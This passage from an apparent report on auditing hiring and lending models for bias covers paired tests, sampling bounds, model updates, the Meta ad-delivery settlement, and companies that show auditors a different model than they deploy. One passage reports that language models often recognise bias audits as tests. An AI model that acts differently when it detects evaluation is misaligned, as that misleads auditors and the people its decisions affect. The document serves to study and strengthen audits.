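Surrounding text still affects some smaller or older models. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) kept the candidates' qualifications the same and changed the job advert. Six small open models gave women lower scores when the advert stressed competition and dominance, and adverts about cooperation partly reversed the penalty. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" led to much lower scores for candidates who were not white. However, the researchers stated each candidate's race outright, which real applications often don't do.

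In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also varied the role the prompt assigned to the model. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. The lists of recommended jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men. An auditor who examined only the lists would have missed most of the difference.

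Models may also react to signs that the prompt is a test. Much of the evidence that they recognise tests comes from safety evaluations, but some now comes from bias audits. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under several names and later asked them what the request had been for. The models called it a fairness or bias test in 89 percent of open-ended answers, but in 2 percent when the applications also differed in quality.

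In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for aid. The racial disparity was $36 when the requests were otherwise identical and $121 when they differed in other ways. The models may have recognised the test, which could explain part of the gap, but equal shares are also the natural answer to identical requests. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave tied rankings to otherwise identical applications even when the only difference was a hobby. Either way, a side-by-side test of such applications is weak evidence of how a model ranks real people, whose applications differ in other ways too.

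### Paired tests and rare triggers

Most of these studies switch the group signal and compare the decisions, which is known as a paired counterfactual test. The method suits claims about disparate treatment because it can reveal changes that cancel in the average. These are the four 2026 models in the study by Gao and colleagues:

| Model | Pairs in which only the white name succeeded | Pairs in which only the Black name succeeded | Share of pairs with different decisions |
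|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the smallest average gap in selection rates of the four models but the most changed decisions. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would therefore rate it best.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with race. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, or respond to a particular name for some other reason. Gao and colleagues used the least random setting and treated the answers as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. An auditor can measure the noise by submitting each application twice unchanged, then with two names from the same group. If 5 percent of decisions changed in those tests, a 7.4 percent change rate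 for names from different groups would be much less alarming. Keita and colleagues included a small baseline of repeated prompts, and other studies would benefit from doing the same.

Test results also depend on how the input signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared ways of indicating that someone is Black or white. With the same type of signal, responses to the two groups were nearly the same, with a correlation of about 0.98, but responses to the same group under different types of signal correlated at only about 0.66. A paired test that changes names therefore supports a claim about names, but not necessarily about dialect or membership of a society for Black engineers.

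Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 applications at random, changes the group signal in each, and finds no changed decisions. By the zero-exception rule, the model's decision may still depend on the group signal for up to about 0.3 percent of applications, or 3,000 in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million pairs with no changed decisions.

Such a test could easily miss a rare trigger. If a model penalises women only when the CV names a certain rugby league, and one application in 10,000 does, a sample of 1,000 pairs has less than a 10 percent chance of including such a CV. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 pairs. Running the model on that many pairs takes little computing, but the auditor also needs 30,000 realistic applications, and invented ones may never mention the league.

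However many clean tests the auditor runs, the limit never reaches zero, and it may no longer hold if different people start to apply.

### Stratifying and looking for trouble

An accountant could fairly object that auditors already deal with uneven financial records. A company may have thousands of routine sales and three strange ones on the last day of the year. Auditors stratify their samples, and the PCAOB also tells them to examine individually any items for which they shouldn't accept sampling risk.

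The same approach works for a model when the auditor can name the kinds of application that raise concern. Suppose there are 20, such as applications with long career breaks or foreign degrees. If no decision changes in 299 random pairs of each kind, or 5,980 pairs in all, the zero-exception rule puts a 1 percent limit on the rate of changed decisions for each kind separately. A separate comparison of selection rates among people with long career breaks would have exposed the model that rejected all women with such breaks.

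The auditor can handle much of the context problem in a similar way, by testing the model with the exact instructions, company text and answer format that the employer will use. If the certificate names these, a gap that appears only with other text doesn't make the certificate false. The certificate would no longer apply if the employer added a sentence about accepting only the top 10 percent. If a vendor's customers write their own prompts, one certificate can't cover all the customers unless the auditor samples prompts as well as applications.

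The comparison with accounting fails when the auditor doesn't know where to look. If customers owe a company $10 million and 20 invoices account for $9 million of it, an auditor who checks those 20 in full knows that errors in the rest can't overstate the total by more than $1 million. The auditor can tell from the recorded amounts which invoices could contain the largest overstatements. For a model, the auditor can count how many people send each kind of application, which limits how many a fault could affect, but can't tell from the applications where the faults are.

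Simple tests may be a poor guide to which inputs are risky. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gave models moral choices with added text that favoured one demographic group or another. The models' preferences without the added text did not predict how far it would shift them, and sometimes they shifted against the group the text favoured. This was true even of frontier reasoning models. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that mentioning a different year affected stereotyping consistently across 13 models, but few auditors would think to group job applications by the year they mention.

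Auditors can also look for problems by testing applications that seem risky. The PCAOB allows them to select suspicious or unusual items but warns that they can't project the results to the entire population. If ten decisions change among 500 CVs chosen because they are unusual, the auditor can't conclude that 2 percent of all applicants face unequal treatment. If none change, the auditor can't conclude that the rate for all applicants is at most 0.6 percent, as they could with a random sample. An auditor should test both random and targeted samples and report the results separately.

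### Assuming that the model is simple or smooth

A few tests can reveal a lot about a model if the auditor knows what kind of function it is. For example, a lender's scorecard might add points for income, savings and years at the same address. If sex adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, one pair of applications that differ only in sex shows that number for every possible applicant. If the effect of sex instead varies linearly with ten other features, eleven well-chosen pairs are enough. A financial auditor's test of an automated control is about as informative, for the same reason. But the model's auditor has to know that the model is a scorecard of this kind, and its outputs on eleven pairs can't prove that.

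Smoothness is a weaker assumption. Suppose that a model scores applicants from 0 to 1, and that for either sex an extra year of experience changes the score by at most 0.02. The auditor tests a man and a woman at 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 40 years, and finds that the two scores are equal in all nine pairs. No applicant is more than 2.5 years from a tested point, so each sex's score differs from its value at the nearest tested point by at most 0.05. The gap between the sexes is therefore at most 0.1 at every level of experience, tested or not.

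The guarantee quickly becomes impractical with more features, because nine test values for each of ten features make about 3.5 billion combinations. Even a gap of 0.1 could change the decision for someone near the cut-off. The auditor also has to know the 0.02 limit. Tests can show that a model breaks such a limit, but they can't prove that it never does. A formal proof requires access to the model's internals, and even then it is only sometimes possible.

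Kearns and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't require smoothness. If the models and the groups both come from restricted enough families, a large random sample gives accurate results for every model and every group at once. This is useful when a developer has tried many models on the same data and presents the one with the best results, because the margin of error already accounts for that choice. But the guarantee concerns disparities weighted by group size, so it can't rule out a rare trigger.

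Both assumptions are hard to defend for language models, which are far more complicated than a scorecard. A small change in wording can change their output substantially. In the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent brought back a gap that had disappeared.

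## What happens when the applicants or the model change

A model that never changes can still pass an audit at one employer and fail at another. Suppose that a model selects 60 percent of applicants who hold a certain qualification and 30 percent of those who don't, whatever their group. Two employers use it:

| | Group A with the qualification | Group B with the qualification | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio |
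|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 1.00 |
| Second employer | 80% | 10% | 54% | 33% | 0.61 |

At the second employer, group A's rate is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.54, and group B's is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.33. An auditor could truthfully certify that the model meets the four-fifths rule at the first employer, but not at the second. A certificate about adverse impact therefore applies to a model only as used on a particular population.

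A claim about disparate treatment holds up better when the applicants change. At both employers, this model treats any two applicants who differ only in their group the same. But an auditor who has only sampled applications can conclude only that the group label changes, for example, fewer than 1 percent of decisions. That figure again describes one population and could be higher in another.

### Carrying a result to new applicants

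In this simple case, the auditor could still help the second employer by publishing the two selection rates, 60 and 30 percent, so that each employer could work out its own impact ratio. If a share *a* of group A and a smaller share *b* of group B hold the qualification, the ratio is (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + *a*). When half of group A holds it, the ratio falls below 0.8 if fewer than 20 percent of group B do. The lowest possible ratio is 0.5, which occurs when everyone in group A has the qualification and nobody in group B does.

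This works because only one yes-or-no feature matters. A model that reads CVs responds to many details, and the auditor can't estimate a separate selection rate for every combination. Calculation also can't make up for types of applicants who were missing from the audit. If none of the first employer's applicants had a foreign degree, the audit contains no evidence about how the model treats people with one.

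The population can also change at a single employer, for example if the employer advertises on a different job site, drops an entry requirement or opens an office in another city. The employer can look for these changes by comparing new applicants with those in the audit set, which is much easier than repeating the audit.

### When the model changes

Even a new cut-off, the smallest change a company can make, can reverse the result. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. At a cut-off that half of the men pass, 42 percent of the women pass, and the impact ratio is 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off so that only 10 percent of the men pass, 6.9 percent of the women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

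Retraining goes further, because it replaces the function that the auditor tested with another one. For a language model, a revised prompt can have a similar effect, as when Karvonen and Marks added a company description and a gap appeared. An employer that rents its model may not even know about a change, since the supplier can replace the model on its own servers and keep the old name. (A company might also swap models deliberately to deceive the auditor, which calls for different defences.)

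If the auditor has kept the old applications, a small update doesn't always require a full new audit. Suppose the old selection rates were 50 percent for men and 45 percent for women. The auditor runs the new version on 299 randomly chosen men and 299 randomly chosen women from the same population, and every decision is the same as before. The zero-exception rule then gives 95 percent confidence, for each group separately, that the update changes fewer than 1 percent of decisions. If so, the new rates are at worst 51 and 44 percent, and the ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.86. But retraining will often change more decisions than that, and the auditor then has to measure the ratio again.

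### Auditing updates in advance

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies when an audit can also cover future versions of a model. In this setting, the auditor sees a random sample of the current model's decisions but not the model itself. The owner then names a family of models from which the replacement will come, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The allowed updates are the members of that family whose demographic parity gap is within a tolerance *ε* of the current model's.

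Earlier work by Yan and Zhang required an updated model to give the same answers as before on a chosen set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that those answers nearly determine the whole model, so the owner could hardly change anything. Their condition allows individual decisions to change as long as the gap stays the same.

They distinguish two tasks. In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one model in the family whose gap matches the current one as closely as the family permits. In strong auditing, the auditor has to identify all the allowed models. For weak auditing of a family with a finite number of models, |*F*|, a sufficient sample size is, up to a constant factor,

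(18 ÷ *ε*²) × ln(8|*F*| ÷ *δ*)

where *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. Taken at face value, with 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 decisions. A million candidates would need about 136,000, so the size of the family matters much less than the tolerance. Halving the tolerance quadruples the sample.

Most families are infinite, since a model's weights can take any value. For these, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, or equal selection rates. It measures how many different patterns of treatment between groups a family can produce, excluding differences that leave the groups' treatment the same. They prove that weak auditing is possible exactly when this dimension is finite, and that the sample needed grows at least in proportion to the dimension divided by *ε*². The SP dimension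 is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how much data is needed to learn a model from a family. In that sense, auditing the gap is no harder than learning the model, and may be easier.

The guarantee offers little practical help with very flexible models. If a family had an SP dimension of one million, the lower bound at a tolerance of 0.05 would be on the order of 400 million decisions. An auditor who instead waits for the actual replacement can estimate its gap to within 0.05 from about 770 people per group. For a company that updates its model a few times a year, testing each new version requires far less data.

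The experiments also suggest that changing the type of model usually changes the gap. Ajarra and Basu started with two logistic regression models, one trained on the COMPAS records and one on data about school students, and considered replacing each with a neural network or a random forest. In the four combinations, at most 12.5 percent of the candidate models had a gap close enough to the original's, and in one almost none did. With 1,000 labelled decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the students, both larger than the experiments' tolerance of 0.005.

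An allowed update is not necessarily fair, since an update that preserves a gap of 0.20 is allowed and one that removes the gap is not. The bounds also assume that applicants still come from the same population. Even an update that preserves the gap can lower the impact ratio if it selects fewer people overall.

### Expiry dates, periods and triggers

Accountants have long reported on systems that change. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a firm's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. The Type 2 auditor samples from the whole period, and so can detect a control that failed in March even if it was working by June.

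A bias auditor can do the same by sampling decisions from January to June, whichever version of the model made them. The report should still give results for each version. Suppose a model selects 50 percent of men every month. It selects 47.5 percent of women from January to May, but an update at the start of June cuts their rate to 30 percent. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89 for the half-year, but only 0.6 for the version now in use.

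A period report describes the past, but an employer wants to know whether it can rely on the model next month. An expiry date, such as the one-year limit in New York's law, restricts how old the evidence may be. This is a crude safeguard, because a supplier can replace a model the day after the audit or leave it unchanged for three years.

Triggers for a new audit fit the problem better. The certificate could lapse when the company retrains the model, moves the cut-off, edits the prompt or starts using the model for another kind of job, or when the applicants change by more than a stated amount. In the example with the qualification, the first employer could require a new audit if the share of group B holding it falls to 25 percent, slightly above the share at which the ratio would drop below 0.8 if group A stayed the same. But a trigger works only if someone notices the event, which is a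 problem with unannounced updates. The employer can rerun a fixed set of applications every week and look for changed decisions, though a language model whose answers vary randomly will change some decisions even without an update.

Continuous monitoring measures outcomes as they occur, for example with the betting test of Chugg and colleagues. It can detect a change even when nobody knows whether the applicants or the model changed. But the employer has to keep collecting data on applicants' groups, and a small employer may need many months to collect enough. The company will usually run the monitoring itself, so an outsider still has to check the figures.

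### The settlement on housing advertisements

The US government's settlement with Meta combined several of these remedies. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as sex and race to decide who saw a housing advertisement, so that the people who saw it differed from the audience the advertiser had chosen. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum.

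The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System. For each housing advertisement, the system compares the make-up of the eligible audience with the make-up of the impressions, or times Meta displayed the advertisement. It weights each user in the eligible audience by the number of advertisements of any kind they had seen in the past 30 days. The "variance" (not the statistical quantity of that name) is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the audience and its share of the impressions. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but receive 40 and 60 percent of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. When a group is receiving too few impressions, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more of its members.

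The targets, which the two sides agreed in January 2023, set the share of advertisements that had to stay within 5 or 10 percent. They rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed level. Every four months, Meta reported its results, and an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked them. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

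| Difference in delivery | Target by April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The 2023 figures left out advertisements that spanned two periods. From 2024, Meta counted each such advertisement in the period when it ended.

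Guidehouse verified compliance in all five of its published reports, which cover January 2023 to August 2024. The reports are evidence about outcomes over 20 months in which Meta was free to retrain its models and the users and advertisements kept changing, whereas a single audit in April 2023 could have shown only that the system worked in its first months. The baseline was recalculated for each advertisement, so the criterion still applied when the population changed. If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the miss and correct the problem, and two misses in a row could have led to court.

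#### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recomputed the differences from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It had no data on individual users. To test the earlier steps, it invented 10 million users and 10,000 advertisements and compared Meta's processing of them with its own. Meta had to estimate race from surnames and postal areas, and Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold at which Meta assigned someone to a race.

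Some of Guidehouse's checks were quite demanding. Where impression counts were inconsistent or samples of the eligible audience were too small, it assumed that the advertisement had missed both limits. Among advertisements with at least 300 impressions, this lowered the share that met the 10 percent limit for race from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1 percent. But if Meta's underlying counts had been wrong, Guidehouse would have had little chance of noticing.

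In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) later tested the system from outside Meta by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care and golf. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs used to study race, the difference by race exceeded 10 percent for every advertisement with the system off and for none with it on. This supports Guidehouse's conclusion, but less independently than it appears, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline. They estimated it by averaging the advertisements for which the system was on, which makes those advertisements look closer to the baseline.

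The system also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8 percent on average, and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 percent. It had much less effect on job and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily, without the binding targets and reviewer that applied to housing. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the impressions of a hair-product advertisement without the system, 55 to 60 percent when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 43 to 44 percent when they labelled it as housing.

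#### What the targets left out

Imana and colleagues also criticise the targets. An advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced between the sexes, because the targets count impressions instead of people. The targets also give equal weight to every advertisement above the minimum size. In a sample of political advertisements used as a stand-in, the largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of the impressions. Meta could therefore have met the 81 percent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't show that it did, but they recommend setting separate targets for small and large advertisements. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of race and sex.

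Repeating an audit doesn't correct a poor criterion, so Guidehouse's fifth report has the same gaps as its first. The reviewer's job was to verify the agreed figures, which the two sides could have changed only by amending the agreement.

#### How the arrangement ended

The settlement bound Meta only for a fixed term, due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither side appears to have tried to end it early. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, listed no filing after January 2023. In May 2026, Meta's developer page *Special Ad Categories* still barred housing advertisers from selecting an audience by sex or postal code but did not mention the Variance Reduction System.

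The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists only the five reports. The period they cover ends almost 22 months before Meta's obligations were due to expire.

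## When the audited company acts strategically

An auditor can measure a model accurately and still be wrong about how a company treats applicants if the company uses a different model on them. Companies often change their models for ordinary business reasons, but a company that could lose customers over a poor result also has a motive to show the auditor a fairer model than the one it uses. Most companies probably don't do this, but an auditor who signs a statement about the deployed model needs to know whether the evidence rules out a substitution.

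### What the audited decisions leave open

Researchers usually treat strategic behavior as a game between the auditor and the company. The auditor submits some applications, called the audit set, and sees the decisions. The deployed model must make the same decisions on the audit set, since the auditor could resubmit it later and compare. It may decide every other application differently from the model the auditor saw. The auditor then asks how large the demographic parity gap could be in a model that matches the decisions on the audit set.

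Yan and Zhang (2022) introduced this way of judging an audit in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They call an audit manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate is within a chosen error, *ε*, of the gap in every model that matches the audited decisions. An ordinary estimate only has to be close to the gap in the model that made those decisions.

The second standard can be far easier to meet, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a model rejects everyone in one group, and members of the other group can submit *n* different applications, all equally common. The auditor wants to know the gap to within 0.25. If the model is fixed, about two dozen randomly sampled decisions are enough for 90 percent confidence, whether *n* is a thousand or a million. If the model may differ outside the audit set, the auditor has to see half of the applications, or 500 of a thousand and 500,000 of a million. If the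 auditor sees any fewer, the model could accept all the unseen applications or reject them all, and no single estimate would be within 0.25 of both results.

An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can do much better. For a linear model, such as a lender's scorecard, the number of decisions needed to determine the model can grow roughly in proportion to the number of features, because the auditor can choose applications that reveal how much each feature counts. Yan and Zhang designed methods that choose each application based on earlier answers. The best method is too hard to compute, even approximately, but their practical version narrowed the range of gaps consistent with the company's answers more than random samples did. Researchers still use it as a baseline, although *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) notes that the supplied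 implementation assumes only two groups.

### Why careful sampling stops helping

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied models flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. If the audit set contains a share *f*₁ of one group and *f*₂ of the other, the gaps that remain possible span a range of width

2 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂)

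Before the audit, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a width of 2. Auditing a tenth of each group reduces the width to 1.8. The formula contains only the number of applications from each group, so which ones the auditor picks doesn't matter. No strategy can therefore beat a random sample with the same number of applications from each group. This also applies to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses, because any pattern of decisions is then possible.

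Real models are less flexible than this, so Godinot and colleagues measured the range of possible gaps for linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. They tried 500 settings on three datasets and audited a random tenth of the data each time. The better a kind of model could fit random labels, the wider its range of possible gaps. On two of the datasets, the range for the most flexible kinds came close to the theoretical maximum.

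The settings that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, with almost no range left on the two larger datasets. This is reassuring about ordinary companies, which have their own reasons to choose such settings, but less so about a strategic one. In most cases, the hardest settings to audit were within one percentage point of the best ones in accuracy, so an auditor can't infer from a model's good performance that it belongs to a restrictive family. A language model that reads CVs is also far more flexible than any model in these tests.

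### How large the gap could be

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the gap could exceed the certified one. They give the company complete freedom outside the audit set and assume that it wants the widest possible gap. Even if the auditor chooses the audit set as well as possible, the gap can grow by at least

(*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*ₘₐₓ

or by zero if this is negative. *B* is the number of audited decisions, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the number of people in the larger group. *N* is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them: everyone whom the audited model rejected in the group with the higher selection rate, and everyone whom it selected in the other. The auditor can fix at most *B* of these decisions. Reversing any of the others changes a group's selection rate by at least 1/*s*ₘₐₓ.

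Suppose that there are two groups of 5,000 and the audited model selects half of each. Then *N* is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. If the auditor examines 1,000 decisions, the bound is

(5,000 − 1,000) ÷ 5,000 = 0.8

The certified gap in selection rates is zero, but a model that selects 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other could have produced the same audited decisions.

Even 0.8 is optimistic, because to achieve it the auditor would have to spend all 1,000 decisions on guarding against a gap in favour of one particular group. The model could then still select everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. The audit set would also badly misrepresent the model, since it would contain only rejected people from one group and selected people from the other. With an ordinary balanced sample that shows the true gap of zero, the worst case is 0.9 in either direction. Verma and colleagues'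 bound for audit sets of that kind gives the same figure.

If the auditor knows that the deployed model is the audited one, only sampling error remains. With 500 people from each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups' rates is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 0.06.

| What the auditor knows | How the auditor chooses 1,000 decisions | Gaps that remain possible |
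|---|---|---|
| The deployed model agrees on the audit set | To guard against a gap in one direction | −1.00 to 0.80 |
| The deployed model agrees on the audit set | Balanced sample | −0.90 to 0.90 |
| The deployed model is the audited model | Random sample, 500 per group | −0.06 to 0.06, with 95 percent confidence |

The first two ranges both have a width of 1.8, as Godinot and colleagues' formula requires. The auditor can move the range but can't narrow it without seeing more decisions.

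The auditor examines 1,000 decisions in every row, so the difference between the last two rows shows how much the auditor gains by knowing that the audited model is the deployed one. Without that knowledge, the auditor would have to examine 9,400 of the 10,000 decisions to get from 0.9 to 0.06. Even that would not help with next year's applicants, because their applications are not in the audit set.

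### How realistic the worst case is

No normal business wants the widest possible gap. An employer would have little use for a model that selects 95 percent of men and 5 percent of women regardless of their qualifications, and somebody would probably notice the disparity. The bound describes what an auditor can rule out from the audited decisions alone, but auditors usually have other evidence, such as the number of women the employer has hired.

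Verma and colleagues also tested less powerful companies, using data on students, German borrowers and the criminal defendants scored by COMPAS. For each audit set, they searched for the most biased model that still agreed with it. They used logistic regression, a simple linear method, on all three datasets and also a small neural network on the student data. Larger audit sets left less room for bias but did not eliminate it, and the gaps were consistently smaller than the theoretical bounds. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, very little room remained once the auditor had seen more than about 50 decisions.

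In the same experiments, specially constructed audit sets did better than random ones, especially for the neural network. An auditor may struggle to repeat this, because the method sorts the whole dataset by the model's decisions and then ranks people by their distance from the model's cut-off or by the model's confidence in its decision. An auditor who has seen only 50 yes-or-no answers doesn't have that information.

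How close a real audit is to the worst case therefore depends largely on what the auditor can establish about the model. If a lender uses a simple scorecard, a modest audit may be enough, provided no other rules can override the score. For a language model, the auditor can rule out few of the ways the model could theoretically behave, and so needs another source of evidence.

### Comparing the answers with private data

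One such source is the auditor's own knowledge of the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who collects labelled examples and becomes suspicious if the model gets too many of them wrong. A company that changes its model's answers to equalise the groups' selection rates will probably make some of those answers incorrect.

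The auditor has to keep the examples private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and plausible, so a public benchmark offers no protection. The method also fails if the correct labels in the auditor's examples already have equal selection rates, because fair answers and accurate ones then look the same. In the paper's mathematical model, the chance of detection in that case is zero.

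The researchers tested the defence on census data, where models predicted whether people in Minnesota had a job, and on photographs of celebrities. With an audit of 100 examples, differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups could go undetected. When they increased the audit to as many as 5,000 examples, the undetectable difference fell to zero in one of four settings, in which the model judged whether the person in a photograph was smiling, but some of it remained in the other three.

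Smiling is easy to judge, so honest models achieve similar accuracy and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Hiring is much harder to judge because nobody knows how most rejected applicants would have performed, and two honest models may disagree about many of them. An auditor could still write a few clear test cases, such as a nurse with and without the required licence. But a model might get all of these right and still treat women worse in borderline cases, where honest models would disagree most.

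### Comparing two sources of decisions

An auditor can avoid judging who deserved the job by checking whether the company gives the auditor and the public the same answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers from a company's official audit interface with the results that ordinary users see. It cites research that found significant discrepancies between TikTok's data interface and its public app during the 2024 European elections. Such discrepancies may be unintentional, but detecting them required a second source.

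The two sources rarely match perfectly even when the company is honest. For example, the audit interface might record an applicant's sex while the public form contains only a name, so the auditor has to guess the sex from the name. The auditor therefore sets a limit on mismatches that an honest company would exceed only about 5 percent of the time.

One simulation used a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The model's true impact ratio for women was 0.24, but the audited company changed enough answers on the audit interface to make the model appear to meet the four-fifths rule. The auditor had 750 queries and guessed people's sex from their first names with 94.2 percent accuracy. Cross-checking 127 of the queries gave a 70 percent chance of detecting the discrepancy. Cross-checking about 340 made detection practically certain, but left fewer queries for estimating the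 impact ratio, which made the estimate less precise.

The auditor also needs to know how often the guesses are wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the test loses its value if this error rate comes from the company, and they recommend getting it from an outside source such as a census. They compare this rule to the requirement that financial auditors be independent.

### Queries that the company can't recognise

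A company can't tailor its answers to an audit set it can't identify. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to hide the audit set from the company. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The company records its model's decision on each one and commits to the record, so that it can't change an entry later without the auditor noticing. The auditor then draws a random audit set from the candidates and looks up those decisions through private information retrieval, which lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no other entries, so the company reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit.

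The auditor also includes some check queries, whose true answers are already known from an independent source such as the company's public service. A wrong answer to any of them exposes the company. With *k* check queries in an audit set of *n*, of which *m* answers are false, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)ᵏ

where *q* is the chance that the company doesn't recognise a check query. In an ordinary audit of 200 men and 200 women, just two false answers can change the measured gap by 0.01, and 50 check queries would miss both about three times in four. If the audit set is hidden, false answers would have to be spread across all the candidates. There would also have to be more of them, since the company can't predict which candidates the auditor will draw.

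Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a company that tries to hide half of its gap. These are some of the results with 50 check queries:

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by sex | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
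| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The percentages come from applying the formula to real datasets, with *q* set at 0.8, not from live audits. They also assume a cautious company that would close the entire gap among the candidates, instead of half, to be reasonably sure of passing whatever the auditor draws. That caution accounts for most of the improvement, which would be smaller for a company willing to take more risk.

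Detection is least likely when the gap is small, but a small gap often matters less, unless the model selects very few people. Detection is also harder when the groups differ in size, because the company needs fewer false answers to change the smaller group's selection rate.

The cryptography is fast enough to use. Looking up one decision in a one-gibibyte database took about 0.12 seconds. The company has to run its model on more inputs than in an ordinary audit, but it doesn't have to alter the model. The candidates still have to resemble real applicants, and hiding the audit set doesn't stop the company from replacing the model afterwards.

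### What financial auditors do about deception

Financial auditors also deal with managers who have reasons to mislead them, but investors read the same accounts that the auditor examined. If management changes a figure after the auditor signs, anyone can compare the two versions. A reader of a bias audit sees the certificate but cannot tell whether the company is using the audited model to make decisions.

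Financial auditors also ask third parties, such as customers who owe money, to confirm a company's records. An auditor of a model could similarly ask applicants what decisions they received. Suppose a lender provides a complete file of its automated decisions from January to June. The auditor calculates the gap from the file, then contacts 299 randomly chosen men and 299 randomly chosen women. If every reply matches the file, the zero-exception rule gives 95 percent confidence, for each group separately, that fewer than 1 percent of the entries are false. The gap in the file can then be wrong by at most about 0.02.

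This result is much stronger than the earlier worst case of 0.9, and it takes only 598 replies. The lender made its decisions before the auditor chose whom to ask, so it could not treat those people differently. The auditor also no longer needs to know which model the lender used, because the result concerns the decisions people received.

Confirmation also has weaknesses. Some applicants won't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. Applicants missing from the file won't receive a letter. The method also works better for automated loan decisions than for hiring, because job applicants usually learn only whether they got an interview, and a recruiter may have overruled the model.

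In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes it unlawful for a public company's officers and directors to fraudulently mislead its financial auditor. Legislators could also require a company to declare that the audited model is the one it uses, and penalise a false declaration. A penalty would make deception less attractive, but it wouldn't narrow the range of gaps consistent with the audited decisions. If the auditor's opinion depends on such a declaration, the auditor should say so in the audit report.

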